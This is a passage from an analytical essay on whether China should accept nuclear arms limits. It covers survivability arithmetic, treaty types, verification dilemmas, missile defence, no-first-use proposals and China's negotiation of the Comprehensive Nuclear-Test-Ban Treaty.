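A set of interceptors stops a certain number of warheads, so treating missile defence as stopping a fixed share of them understates the harm to the smaller force. In the example, 40 of the 200 weapons survive, so a defence that can stop 20 halves the retaliation. A country with 2,000 weapons and the same survival rate has 400 left and lands 380. If the defence doubles in size, the small country lands nothing and the large one still lands 360. A limited defence could therefore worry China a great deal even if it didn't worry Russia.

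A freeze on numbers fixes only one of the three quantities, so the weaker side can still raise the other two. If it hides its missiles well enough to double the share that survives, 200 × 0.4 × 0.25 again gives 20. A country can also put several warheads on each missile if the treaty counts launchers, but not if it counts warheads. So the harm is greatest when a treaty counts warheads and also bans improvements to them.

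### Four kinds of limit

The table applies the same illustrative figures to different treaties. The weaker side starts with 200 weapons and the stronger with 4,000. A fifth of the weaker side's weapons survive an attack. Of those, half get past the stronger side's defences if the treaty stops the defences from improving, and a quarter do if it doesn't.

| Limit | Weaker side may have | Stronger side may have | Weapons the weaker side can land |
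|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 200 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Fixed ratio of 20 to 1, with both sides cut by half | 100 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Shared ceiling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Freeze that also covers defences | 200 | 4,000 | 20 |

A fixed ratio is the worst kind of limit for the weaker side. Equal percentage cuts, though they sound fair, leave the attacker with twenty weapons for every one it has to destroy, so there is no reason to expect a larger share of the weaker side's weapons to survive an attack. Even without cuts, a fixed ratio would let the weaker side grow to 400 weapons only if the stronger side grew to 8,000.

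Countries have accepted unequal ratios when they got something else in return. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. The United States also agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home (*The Purposes of Arms Control*, 2018).

A shared ceiling of 1,000 does not hurt the weaker side in this example. It can build the extra 200 weapons it needs and still be well under the limit. Its rival has to scrap three-quarters of its arsenal, which leaves it one weapon per target instead of twenty, so more than a fifth of the weaker side's weapons would probably survive an attack. Defences would then have to stop nine out of ten survivors to keep a force of 1,000 from landing 20. Getting the stronger side to agree is difficult, especially if it also has to deter someone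 else.

The difference between a freeze and a shared ceiling is shrinking for China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, with more in production. A ceiling of 1,000 would leave room for about 380 more. But according to Cheng, the Pentagon expects China to reach 1,000 by 2030 and to keep adding warheads until at least 2035, so that ceiling would soon restrict its growth.

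The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) set a precedent for a freeze that also covers defences. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to hold missile launchers at their existing levels and to accept major limits on missile defence. Such a freeze protects the share of weapons that get through, but not the share that survive a first strike. If the stronger side makes its missiles accurate enough to halve the number of survivors, the weaker side is back to landing 10 weapons.

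### The cost of being inspected

Any limit on numbers needs verification, which weakens a small force more than a large one. Suppose an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of the launchers it can locate. A country that shows inspectors all its 20 launchers would have one left after an attack. If it had five more that the attacker didn't know about, it would have six left. A country with 400 known launchers would have 20 left, or 25 if it had five more hidden. If both countries then revealed their hidden launchers, the small one would lose about four-fifths of its surviving force and the large one about a fifth.

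The political scientists Coe and Vaynman see this dilemma as the main obstacle to all arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that it puts the country's security at risk. They think this is why agreements to limit weapons are so rare, even though arming is expensive for everyone. Better technology may not help. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI make it easier to check an agreement, but the same information can give the other side a military advantage. War on the Rocks has since applied the argument to checking limits on AI itself.

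Announcing the number of China's mobile launchers would help an attacker even if their locations stayed secret. An attacker that has located 20 launchers can strike with some confidence if it knows that there are only 20, but if there might be 30, it has to assume that some will survive and be used to retaliate. China has long relied on this doubt, but Wu writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the doubt has to be large enough to deter an attack. This helps explain Fu Cong's request for "a certain degree of ambiguity".

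The case for secrecy is much weaker for missiles in silos. Researchers outside government found China's three new silo fields in commercial satellite images, so declaring them would reveal little. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists about 320 silos for one type of missile, the DF-31A, with only 30 warheads assigned to them. It also lists 124 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, with 180 warheads. A treaty that counted only silos would leave out the weapons most likely to survive an attack.

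### How many would survive?

The share of Chinese weapons that would survive a first strike is secret, and probably nobody knows it exactly, but scholars have tried to estimate it. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. It found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". Wu was more pessimistic about 2010 than Fravel and Medeiros were.

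Wu concluded that China must have a very low standard for what deters an attack. A notice for his talk on this research, the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, gives two reasons: Chinese thinking emphasizes the nuclear taboo, the strong international norm against using nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders have cared more about keeping political control of the weapons than about ensuring they survive.

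*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. It assumes that the United States attacks the silos with accurate nuclear warheads launched from submarines. For 2035, it also assumes that China keeps warheads on half of its silo-based missiles in peacetime and gives every missile brigade now deployed or in development its full set of launchers. In a crisis, the mobile launchers move to underground sites away from their bases. The chances of American sensors finding them come from Wu's study.

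On these assumptions, no silo-based missile survives an attack today, and only two or three survive in 2035. Few mobile missiles survive if the attack comes in peacetime. If China's forces are on high alert, at most 22 mobile launchers survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. This assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that some Chinese warheads fail.

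The rest of China's force adds little in this account. China has six missile submarines, but they are far noisier than American or Russian ones. American and allied navies could probably confine them to waters from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States. China also has a few bombers that may carry nuclear missiles, but they aren't suited to striking the United States.

Thirty warheads, each many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, would devastate American cities. But supporters of stronger American missile defences want to be able to stop that many. If the Pentagon is right that China will have at least 1,000 warheads by then, China could retaliate with about 3 per cent of its stockpile, and interceptors might stop some of those warheads.

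The result supports the Chinese case in that China's margin is thin enough for improved defences to wipe it out. But it also undermines that case, because adding weapons can be a very poor way to restore the margin. China is adding some 350 silos, and in the model only two or three silo-based missiles survive. A treaty banning all of those silos would hardly have reduced China's retaliation, though a cap on mobile launchers would have reduced it more.

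The model may also make China look weaker than it is. CSIS itself warns that the United States would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and that an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. American cruise missiles could make up part of the shortfall, but they can't reach silos deep inside China, and a war might already have depleted them.

China might also fire its silo missiles before the attack landed. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting this approach, known as early warning counterstrike. It would save many missiles without adding any, but a false alarm could lead China to launch them. For now China has only three early-warning satellites, according to CSIS.

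An attacker can also use non-nuclear weapons to reduce the share of an arsenal that survives. CSIS points to June 2025, when Israel said it had destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of the total. Iran fired 150 missiles at Israel in its first two waves and only tens in the next ones. Israel had spent years preparing and had smuggled attack drones into Iran. The United States could not count on the same control of the air over China, which is much larger and better defended, but Chinese planners can hardly ignore the example.

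### What Chinese strategists feared

Chinese experts had worried for years about America's defences and its non-nuclear weapons. Cunningham and Fravel read the PLA's books on doctrine and more than sixty articles from *Foreign Military Arts*, a journal of the Academy of Military Science, and interviewed military and civilian experts in Beijing in 2014. They could not interview anyone who planned or ran nuclear operations. At the time, about 83 Chinese warheads could reach the United States.

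The experts regarded missile defence as the most serious threat. American officials said their defences in East Asia were meant for North Korean missiles, but most of the experts thought the defences far exceeded what was needed against North Korea. They worried that new radars could tell warheads from decoys, and they expected the system to grow. Some thought even ineffective defences could start an arms race if governments believed they worked.

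Experts disagreed about conventional prompt global strike, an American programme to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. Most did not think it would let the United States disarm China, because American intelligence was not good enough to find all the mobile or concealed missiles. A minority worried that a non-nuclear option would tempt American leaders to risk trying. One imagined the United States destroying a nuclear missile, claiming to have mistaken it for a conventional one, and repeating the "mistake" until little was left of China's deterrent.

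They most feared conventional strike and missile defences in combination. Better surveillance would find the mobile missiles, fast and accurate weapons would destroy most of them, and interceptors would shoot down the rest. Both shares in the formula would then fall together. Interviewees said the PLA's nuclear planners already expected defences and conventional strike to greatly affect the size of China's force. The 2013 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* called for more intercontinental missiles that could get through American defences, along with faster mobile launchers, gliding warheads and multiple warheads.

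The experts disagreed on how many weapons had to get through. One said at least ten. At an unofficial meeting with Americans, a Chinese participant said China needed 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. By this rule, China would need another missile for each new interceptor, so no fixed limit on missiles would be safe for China for long unless interceptors were limited too. Several others thought China had no need to expand its arsenal and could hide and move its missiles better instead.

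A freeze is much less dangerous for a country with a low standard for how many weapons must get through. If one is enough, the 200 weapons in the earlier example are sufficient until defences stop more than 97 per cent of the survivors. If the country insists on 20, the first improvement in defences leaves it short. China seems to have had a low standard during most of the years when it refused limits, so its argument that limits are dangerous is weaker for those years than for today.

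### Did the United States use treaties to keep its lead?

Chinese officials also believed that the United States wanted this result. The American historian John Maurer has found a good deal of support for that belief in American dealings with the Soviet Union. Maurer (2018) points out in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that the United States had a head start, so freezing the arms race at any point would have preserved its lead.

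American proposals of the early Cold War fit this description. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, every other country would have given up the right to make nuclear bombs, while the United States kept its own for the time being and promised to disarm eventually. In the test-ban talks, the Eisenhower administration tried to stop the Soviets from catching up on the data needed to make warheads small enough for missiles. The first American proposals for SALT would have frozen Soviet missiles while the United States was still ahead.

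Soviet leaders refused these offers, much as China later did. They would not accept fewer nuclear rights than the United States had, and they signed the 1963 test ban only after catching up in atmospheric testing.

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had nearly as many weapons as the United States, so the United States could not get an openly unequal treaty. In private, American officials still hoped for an advantage. Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, also by Maurer. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Nixon that under SALT I the United States could stay ahead by making its Minuteman missiles more accurate. The treaty limited launchers, so the Soviets could not compensate by building more. In the formula, greater accuracy could reduce the share of Soviet weapons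 that would survive, while the treaty limited their number.

The START I treaty of 1991 went further by requiring the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy intercontinental missiles and cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly 50 per cent. The United States had no heavy missiles and was already below the weight limit, so it had no similar cuts to make. Maurer argues that the treaty began a period of American superiority in counterforce weapons.

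Maurer thinks the United States should go on using treaties in this way, so he may see more deliberate planning in the record than there was. He accepts that these treaties also served both sides. Nixon's secretary of state, William Rogers, and his chief arms control official, Gerard Smith, wanted to ban missile defences because they thought them dangerous for everybody. When the Pentagon demanded four defence sites for every Soviet one, the Soviets held out for equal numbers and got them. The record shows that powerful American officials did seek an edge, and that they were most successful when the limits looked equal. But this evidence comes from treaties with the Soviet Union, which had enough weapons to bargain with and chose to sign.

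### Could China have bargained for limits on defences?

If American defences make a cap dangerous, China could ask for limits on defences too. The United States has accepted such limits before. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites to give American cities and missiles some protection against a Soviet or Chinese attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, part of SALT I, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two sites each, and later one.

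China had not signed the treaty but was one of its main beneficiaries. By the time China's first missile able to reach Washington entered service in 1981, the treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had ruled out a nationwide American missile defence. It was still in force when Huang Hua made China's offer in 1982. The same offer would have been riskier for China after 2001, when the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty.

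In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment urged China to work out what it would want from Washington in return for meeting American concerns. China had not said whether it thought arms control short of reductions could make it safer. That year Fu Cong was willing to discuss missile defence but not China's own numbers, which left him with little to trade.

There is good reason to doubt that the United States would have agreed. Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, advises it not to limit weapons in which it has a decisive advantage, such as missile defence, and recommends equal limits on long-range nuclear forces instead. China could still expand its arsenal under an equal limit, but the limit would not protect it against better American missile defences.

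Washington has also avoided saying whether it accepts that China will always be able to retaliate. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought something must be seriously wrong if the United States could not answer the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" China has since condemned Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile defence, as a search for "absolute security".

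A narrower bargain might be easier to reach. CSIS suggests that the United States could put short-range interceptors around its own missile fields. The interceptors would protect those missiles from a first strike but would not protect American cities from retaliation, so they would do little to weaken China's deterrent.

China has more to offer in arms talks than it used to. Nixon's government accepted limits on defences when Congress would not pay for a large system and the Soviets were making rapid progress on theirs. Maurer advises the United States that only a strong weapons programme will get its rivals to negotiate, and the same reasoning applies to China. Washington had little to gain in the 1980s from a Chinese promise to stop at about 200 warheads, but it would gain a good deal more from a promise to stop at 620 now.

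Even then, China could not be sure that limits on defences would last. The 1972 treaty allowed research to continue and let either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Pentagon and White House officials had insisted on the right to leave, and some saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology was ready. If the United States left a future treaty under a similar clause, China could leave too, but it might need years to build the weapons it had given up.

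## Can a no-first-use pledge take the place of limits?

The agreement China has proposed most persistently would govern how the nuclear powers may use their weapons, without restricting the weapons themselves. China wants limits on numbers to come later. If no country will strike first, each needs only enough weapons to retaliate, and weapons for destroying the other side's missiles have no purpose. A country with a few hundred warheads can then feel as safe as one with 4,000, and the larger power could scrap most of its warheads at little risk.

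China has long planned its force roughly this way. But the argument works only for governments that believe the pledge, and a government can drop a pledge in a day.

### The proposals

The first attempt at a joint pledge, China's 1964 call for a world summit, got little response. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded in a confidential history that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was the only leader of a nuclear power to reply favourably. The United States did not reply, and France's president, Charles de Gaulle, tried without success to interest China in verified cuts to missiles and bombers instead.

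China carried out its third nuclear test on 9 May 1966 and repeated its no-first-use pledge in the announcement, which the FAS Newsletter's *Chinese Announce 3rd Nuclear Test* (1966) reprinted. Zhou Enlai also complained in public that Washington had rejected China's disarmament proposals, and said that China therefore had to test. The two countries had no diplomatic relations and talked through their ambassadors in Warsaw. The American ambassador, John Gronouski, then asked his Chinese counterpart whether Zhou meant that China would consider a test ban linked to a mutual no-first-use agreement.

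The proposed deal would have bound both countries not to use nuclear weapons first, and China to stop testing in the atmosphere. China had already pledged no first use, so its only new obligation would have been the limit on tests. The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966) reported from Tokyo that China had rejected the deal in the *People's Daily*, which called it "a fraud" to draw China into the 1963 test ban. China said it would not join that treaty under any circumstances.

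China had some reason for suspicion. In ACDA's account, Gronouski was only asking a question, and the Chinese press presented it as an American proposal. A year earlier the Soviet Union had suggested discussing a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, and ACDA recorded that Washington found the idea completely unacceptable. So the United States may well have had nothing to offer. But China did not try to find out, and its reply suggests that it would not have given up atmospheric testing in exchange for a mutual pledge.

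In January 1994, China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft Treaty on Mutual No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons. It never published the text, so the title is the best guide to what the treaty would have required. Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge in November 1993, but in September 1994 it and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim them at each other.

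In November 1996 China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said that his government accepted an American proposal that the two countries stop aiming missiles at each other, but wanted to add mutual no first use so that the agreement would "have real content" (quoted by the Acronym Institute). His concern was reasonable, because crews can re-aim missiles quickly. The United States was willing to agree only about targeting, and the agreement the two governments announced in June 1998 covered nothing else.

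By then China had also changed its mind about linking a test ban to promises about the use of nuclear weapons. In 1966 it had called a rather similar link a fraud. In June 1994 it submitted *Proposed wording for the CTBT article on "Security assurances for States parties"* (1994) to the negotiators of a comprehensive test ban. Security assurances are mainly promises not to attack or threaten other countries with nuclear weapons.

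The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) contains the only draft of a no-first-use treaty that China has published. China submitted the initiative to a meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members in July 2024. The draft is very short and is addressed to the five recognised nuclear powers. Each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances", and would support the early conclusion of a separate treaty protecting countries without nuclear weapons. The no-first-use treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could leave if extraordinary events put its "supreme interests" at risk. China suggested a political statement as an alternative.

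The draft has no provision for verification, no definition of first use and no notice period for leaving. It would not limit the number, type or readiness of anyone's weapons. It also would not bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, which have nuclear weapons but are not among the five.

### The objections

American officials rejected the 2024 proposal within weeks. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that China's "rapid and opaque buildup" cast doubt on the proposal's purpose. China had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and reducing nuclear risks, and it would not even discuss American questions about its no-first-use policy.

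William Alberque made the fullest case against the proposal in a paper for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu. One of his objections is that nobody can verify a promise about what a government would do in a war. If China's leaders were losing a war over Taiwan, or feared for their own survival, he does not think the pledge would stop them from considering a nuclear strike. He points out that Indian officials have openly discussed dropping their country's similar pledge, and argues that the Soviet pledge of 1982 did not rule out pre-emptive strikes. (The CIA study he cites on the Soviet case dates from 1973, nine years before that pledge.)

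China has not really answered this objection. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), written for the treaty's review conference that spring, again accepts only voluntary openness about nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count warheads if a government lets them in, but they cannot check whether it intends to keep a no-first-use pledge.

Alberque also argues that no first use favours whichever side has the stronger conventional forces. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because the Soviet Union had far more troops and tanks in Europe, and Pakistan makes the same threat against India. China probably thinks it could win a conventional war over Taiwan, close to its own coast, and the chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons helps deter it from starting one. Alberque argues that China might start that war if the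 United States gave up first use.

This is a serious objection to a mutual pledge today, but it does not show that China's own pledge was always easy to keep. China kept it while Soviet armoured divisions stood on its northern border, when threatening first use might have been useful. China replies that nobody can win a nuclear war and that mutual pledges would build trust and help to prevent an arms race. Gareth Evans, a former foreign minister of Australia, which is an American ally, adds that keeping the option of first use is also dangerous. An enemy that fears a surprise attack may put its forces on high alert, or misread the other side's intentions and strike first.

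The United States also promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended deterrence. Marshall Billingslea, arms control envoy in the first Trump administration, told the *Washington Times* that "there are scenarios where we might be the first to use these weapons". Successive administrations have refused to rule out first use. In the 2026 working paper, China calls for such guarantees to end as soon as possible and for countries to bring home any nuclear weapons they keep abroad. This position is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade Japan or South Korea, which rely on the American guarantee.

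Alberque fears that North Korea would become more aggressive if the United States gave up first use. A general pledge would carry that danger, but China's draft covers only attacks on the other parties to it, so the United States could still threaten North Korea with first use.

Alberque's harshest charge is that the proposals are a distraction. He argues that China announced its pledge in 1964 to deflect anger at its first test, offered a treaty in 1994 because other countries were criticising it for continuing to test, and revived the idea in 2024 to draw attention away from its build-up. The dates fit his account, but China also called for a joint pledge when it entered the United Nations in 1971, and Qian asked Washington for one four months after China had stopped testing. China's motives would matter less if it were willing to explain the pledge. Its refusal to answer American questions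 undermines the 2024 offer more than the timing does.

Many countries without nuclear weapons still like the idea. The Non-Aligned Movement, which was formed in the Cold War by countries outside both blocs and includes 117 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called for no-first-use policies at the treaty's 2026 review conference. In May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included a similar call in his first draft of the final document, according to *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), an account by the British campaign group Salisbury CND. Viet also wanted the nuclear powers to change their doctrines and forces to match, which would require more of China than China's own draft does.

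### What counts as first use?

The pledge clearly rules out China starting a nuclear war, but it is much less clear about what China would do if the United States used conventional weapons to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles. If China kept its promise, it could lose its deterrent without being allowed to use it, but replying with nuclear weapons would make it the first to use them.

In the mid-2000s, Chinese strategists debated whether the no-first-use pledge should still hold if, in a war over Taiwan, the United States attacked China's nuclear forces, or targets such as the Three Gorges Dam, without using nuclear weapons. A 2004 textbook for the missile forces raised the option of publicly lowering the threshold for nuclear use to deter such attacks. China kept the pledge unchanged, but the debate left foreign governments unsure whether it was still unconditional.

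Cunningham and Fravel (2016), in *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, call this doubt "limited ambiguity" and argue that its main purpose is to deter conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. Chinese experts told them in 2014 that the government had decided how it would respond but would not make the decision public. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack had effects like those of a nuclear one, such as spreading radiation or wiping out China's ability to strike back. The PLA's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* recommends letting different people "speak with different voices" at times, because this can deter better than a single message.

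Cunningham and Fravel also found that the pledge's ambiguity lets China keep fewer weapons than it would need if it followed the pledge strictly, because an attacker has to worry about a nuclear reply to a conventional strike. A tight ceiling on Chinese weapons could therefore give China a reason to make its pledge vaguer, and a stricter pledge could give it a reason to want more weapons.

The ambiguity creates risks for China. In a crisis, the United States might mistake a Chinese warning for preparations to launch. It might decide that China was bluffing and attack anyway, or conclude that the pledge had many more exceptions and build up its own forces. Cunningham and Fravel thought China preferred these dangers to an arms race, and in 2016 they expected its arsenal to grow only modestly. China has since more than doubled its arsenal without removing the ambiguity.

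The Pentagon believes China's no-first-use pledge has wide exceptions. It judged in an annual report, described by the *Washington Times* in 2024, that China probably plans for nuclear strikes after non-nuclear attacks that threaten its nuclear forces or their command systems. It also thought China would use nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Using them to avoid losing a conventional war would plainly break the pledge, but this is an American judgement about what China would do, and China has never announced such a policy.

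### Launching before the missiles land

When Cunningham and Fravel wrote in 2016, Chinese strategists were still debating whether an early warning counterstrike, or launch on warning, would be consistent with no first use. The argument that it would is fairly strong if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already fired nuclear weapons and waiting for them to explode would only let them destroy China's means of reply.

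China would be acting on what its sensors showed, so if it responded to a false alarm, it would start the nuclear war itself. It also could not be certain from sensor data whether an approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead, so it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons by mistake.

China seems to be close to having this option. The Washington Times (2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders might have 25 minutes to check the warning and decide, though far fewer if the attack came from a nearby submarine. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could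 launch many from silos at once.

China has not confirmed that it plans to launch on warning. In its 2025 white paper, it spoke of improving early warning and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this is less than the Pentagon claims. Cheng finds more Chinese interest in launching on warning and in tactical nuclear weapons, but no change in the no-first-use policy.

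How safe this would be depends partly on how China checks its warnings. A common safeguard requires two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, to detect an attack independently. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture* warns that Chinese interest in merging the sensors' data, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could weaken that safeguard.

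### Keeping warheads away from missiles

China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles has been the best visible evidence that it means its pledge. Before a surprise attack, crews would have to move the warheads to the launchers and fit them, and foreign satellites might see some of this. An adversary doesn't have to trust China's intentions as long as China's forces need that time to prepare.

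Storing warheads apart from missiles is hard to combine with launching on warning. A missile without a warhead cannot be fired usefully within half an hour, so China must keep warheads on at least some of its missiles in peacetime if it wants that option. Separate storage is even harder with submarines because, as Alberque points out, crews must load the warheads before leaving port. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all the older missiles on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In July 2026 China fired what was probably one of the older missiles more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, testing its full range for the first time.

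Outsiders know less about the warheads than about the missiles. By late 2025 the Pentagon thought China had put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos, but a silo can hold a missile without a warhead. Rust's count of 24 deployed warheads that autumn suggests China still kept nearly all of its roughly 600 warheads in storage. If so, China had begun to move away from its old practice of storing warheads but had not ended it.

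China could make the pledge more believable by letting other countries check that its warheads were still in storage. But those inspections would endanger China in much the same way as inspections under a limit on numbers. China's draft avoids this danger only by leaving out verification.

### Neither a substitute nor a good reason to refuse

China does not describe the pledge as a replacement for disarmament. The programme it put to the UN General Assembly in 1994 combined a no-first-use treaty with a test ban, an end to making nuclear material for weapons, and a convention banning nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Fact Sheet* (2004). In 2026 China called mutual no first use part of a "logical first step". The Non-Aligned Movement likewise wants no first use only as "an interim measure".

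A mutual no-first-use pledge could not replace limits. It would leave the United States free to build more accurate missiles and better defences, and China free to add warheads. If either government stopped believing the other, China's forces would be as vulnerable as before.

The pledge gives China one sound argument against a low ceiling. A country that will not fire first must have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, so it needs more than a country with the same kind of force that is ready to strike first. But this argument doesn't apply to a ceiling well above China's current arsenal. If China had a mutual pledge it believed, it would have less to fear from any limit.

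China has not treated the pledge as a fixed condition for accepting limits either. In 1966 it would not consider giving up atmospheric tests in return for a mutual no-first-use pledge. In September 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although the United States, Britain and France had still not agreed to the no-first-use treaty it had proposed.

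## When did China accept limits that held it back?

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, on 24 September 1996, after carrying out 45 tests. The United States had carried out 1,030, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The National Interest's *America's Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Is Too Valuable to ‘Unsign’* gives 1,054, which includes 24 joint tests with Britain. The treaty set the same rule for both countries but left the United States with data from about 23 times as many explosions. In 1963 China had called a test ban a fraud for much the same reason.

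Without tests, weapons designers can't be sure that a new kind of warhead works, and China still wanted smaller, lighter ones. The Carnegie Endowment reported that American supporters of the treaty argued ratification would help stop countries such as China from proving sophisticated designs.

Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe the test ban as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. China had already joined treaties keeping nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, but these did not restrict its arsenal in practice.

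### The negotiation

On 5 October 1993 China announced that it wanted a test ban by 1996 at the latest. Gill and Medeiros infer that its leaders had already decided in principle to sign, perhaps expecting to keep testing until the treaty took effect.

Talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that then had 38 members. Most of the nuclear powers wanted an exception. Britain and France wanted to keep the right to conduct safety tests, and the United States wanted to be able to leave after ten years. China wanted to allow "peaceful nuclear explosions" for civilian purposes. The three Western powers dropped their exceptions first, and the Acronym Institute recorded that China had still not dropped its own.

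China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, explained the demand in a speech on 6 June 1996, which the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) summarised. He said that no disarmament treaty should hold back a country's scientific and economic development, and that peaceful nuclear explosions might be especially useful to a populous country with few natural resources. He admitted that they were hard to tell apart from weapons tests. An exception for them would therefore have let China go on learning about weapons.

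China had three other main demands:

- It wanted the treaty to include promises of no first use and security assurances.
- It wanted the treaty to take effect only after every country able to carry out a nuclear test had joined.
- It wanted strict conditions for inspections, which it feared the West would use for spying.

Sha argued that inspection requests should rest mainly on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, because few countries had good satellites and sensors of their own. He ruled out evidence from spies. China also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute.

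In the same speech, Sha said China would accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions if a later conference could reconsider it, and he withdrew China's proposed article on no first use and security assurances. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests* reported that the United States complained that the offer depended on concessions by Russia and the West.

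China tested again two days later. The foreign ministry announced one more test before September and a moratorium after that, in a statement that Sha sent to the conference (*Letter dated 10 June 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*, 1996). China carried out that last test on 29 July and began the moratorium the next day.

As a compromise, an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 council members, halfway between a bare majority of 26 and the 34 that China wanted. Despite China's resistance, countries may also cite their own technical intelligence alongside the network's data. But China got what it wanted on the treaty's entry into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel. India refused to sign and blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

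*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the Chinese delegation, says that China was "not entirely satisfied" with the treaty's text but thought it was the best available.

### Signed but not ratified

China's government sent the test ban treaty to the national legislature in 1999, but the legislature has still not ratified it. The US Senate voted the treaty down that October. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) lists China, the United States and Russia among the countries holding out. The treaty has therefore never taken effect.

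China stopped testing before it signed the treaty, and did not resume after India and Pakistan tested in 1998 or after the Senate vote. The Independent reported Sha as saying that China would not test while its legislature was considering the treaty. A sceptic could still say that China signed because its own demand about who had to join made the treaty unlikely ever to bind it. In practice, China's own moratorium has limited its testing, and China could end it at any time.

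The United States now disputes that China has kept its word. It alleges that China conducted an undeclared test near Lop Nor in June 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*. China denies testing. In September 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments had been discussing the matter confidentially. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. The treaty's short-notice inspections could help settle such a dispute, but only once the treaty is in force.

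If the allegation is true, China broke its promise at least once, but it would still have given up most of the testing it needed to develop new warheads.

### Why did China sign?

The decision divided the Chinese government. Weapons scientists and many in the military said that China was "not technically ready" for a ban, though they did not oppose one outright. They pointed out that the United States had a large, well-funded programme for keeping its warheads reliable without tests, and might later build effective missile defences. The foreign ministry wanted to sign. Gill and Medeiros reconstructed the dispute partly from interviews in Beijing, and their account is relevant to four explanations for the outcome.

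#### Pressure

China was under considerable pressure to stop nuclear testing. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and in August it froze government grants for the rest of the year. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, formally protested. Some analysts think China cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid.

But China tested twice more in 1996. Japan also considered withholding its low-interest loans, which were worth far more than the grants, but decided not to. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion. The money may have made signing more attractive, but the threat of losing it had not stopped the tests.

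#### Image

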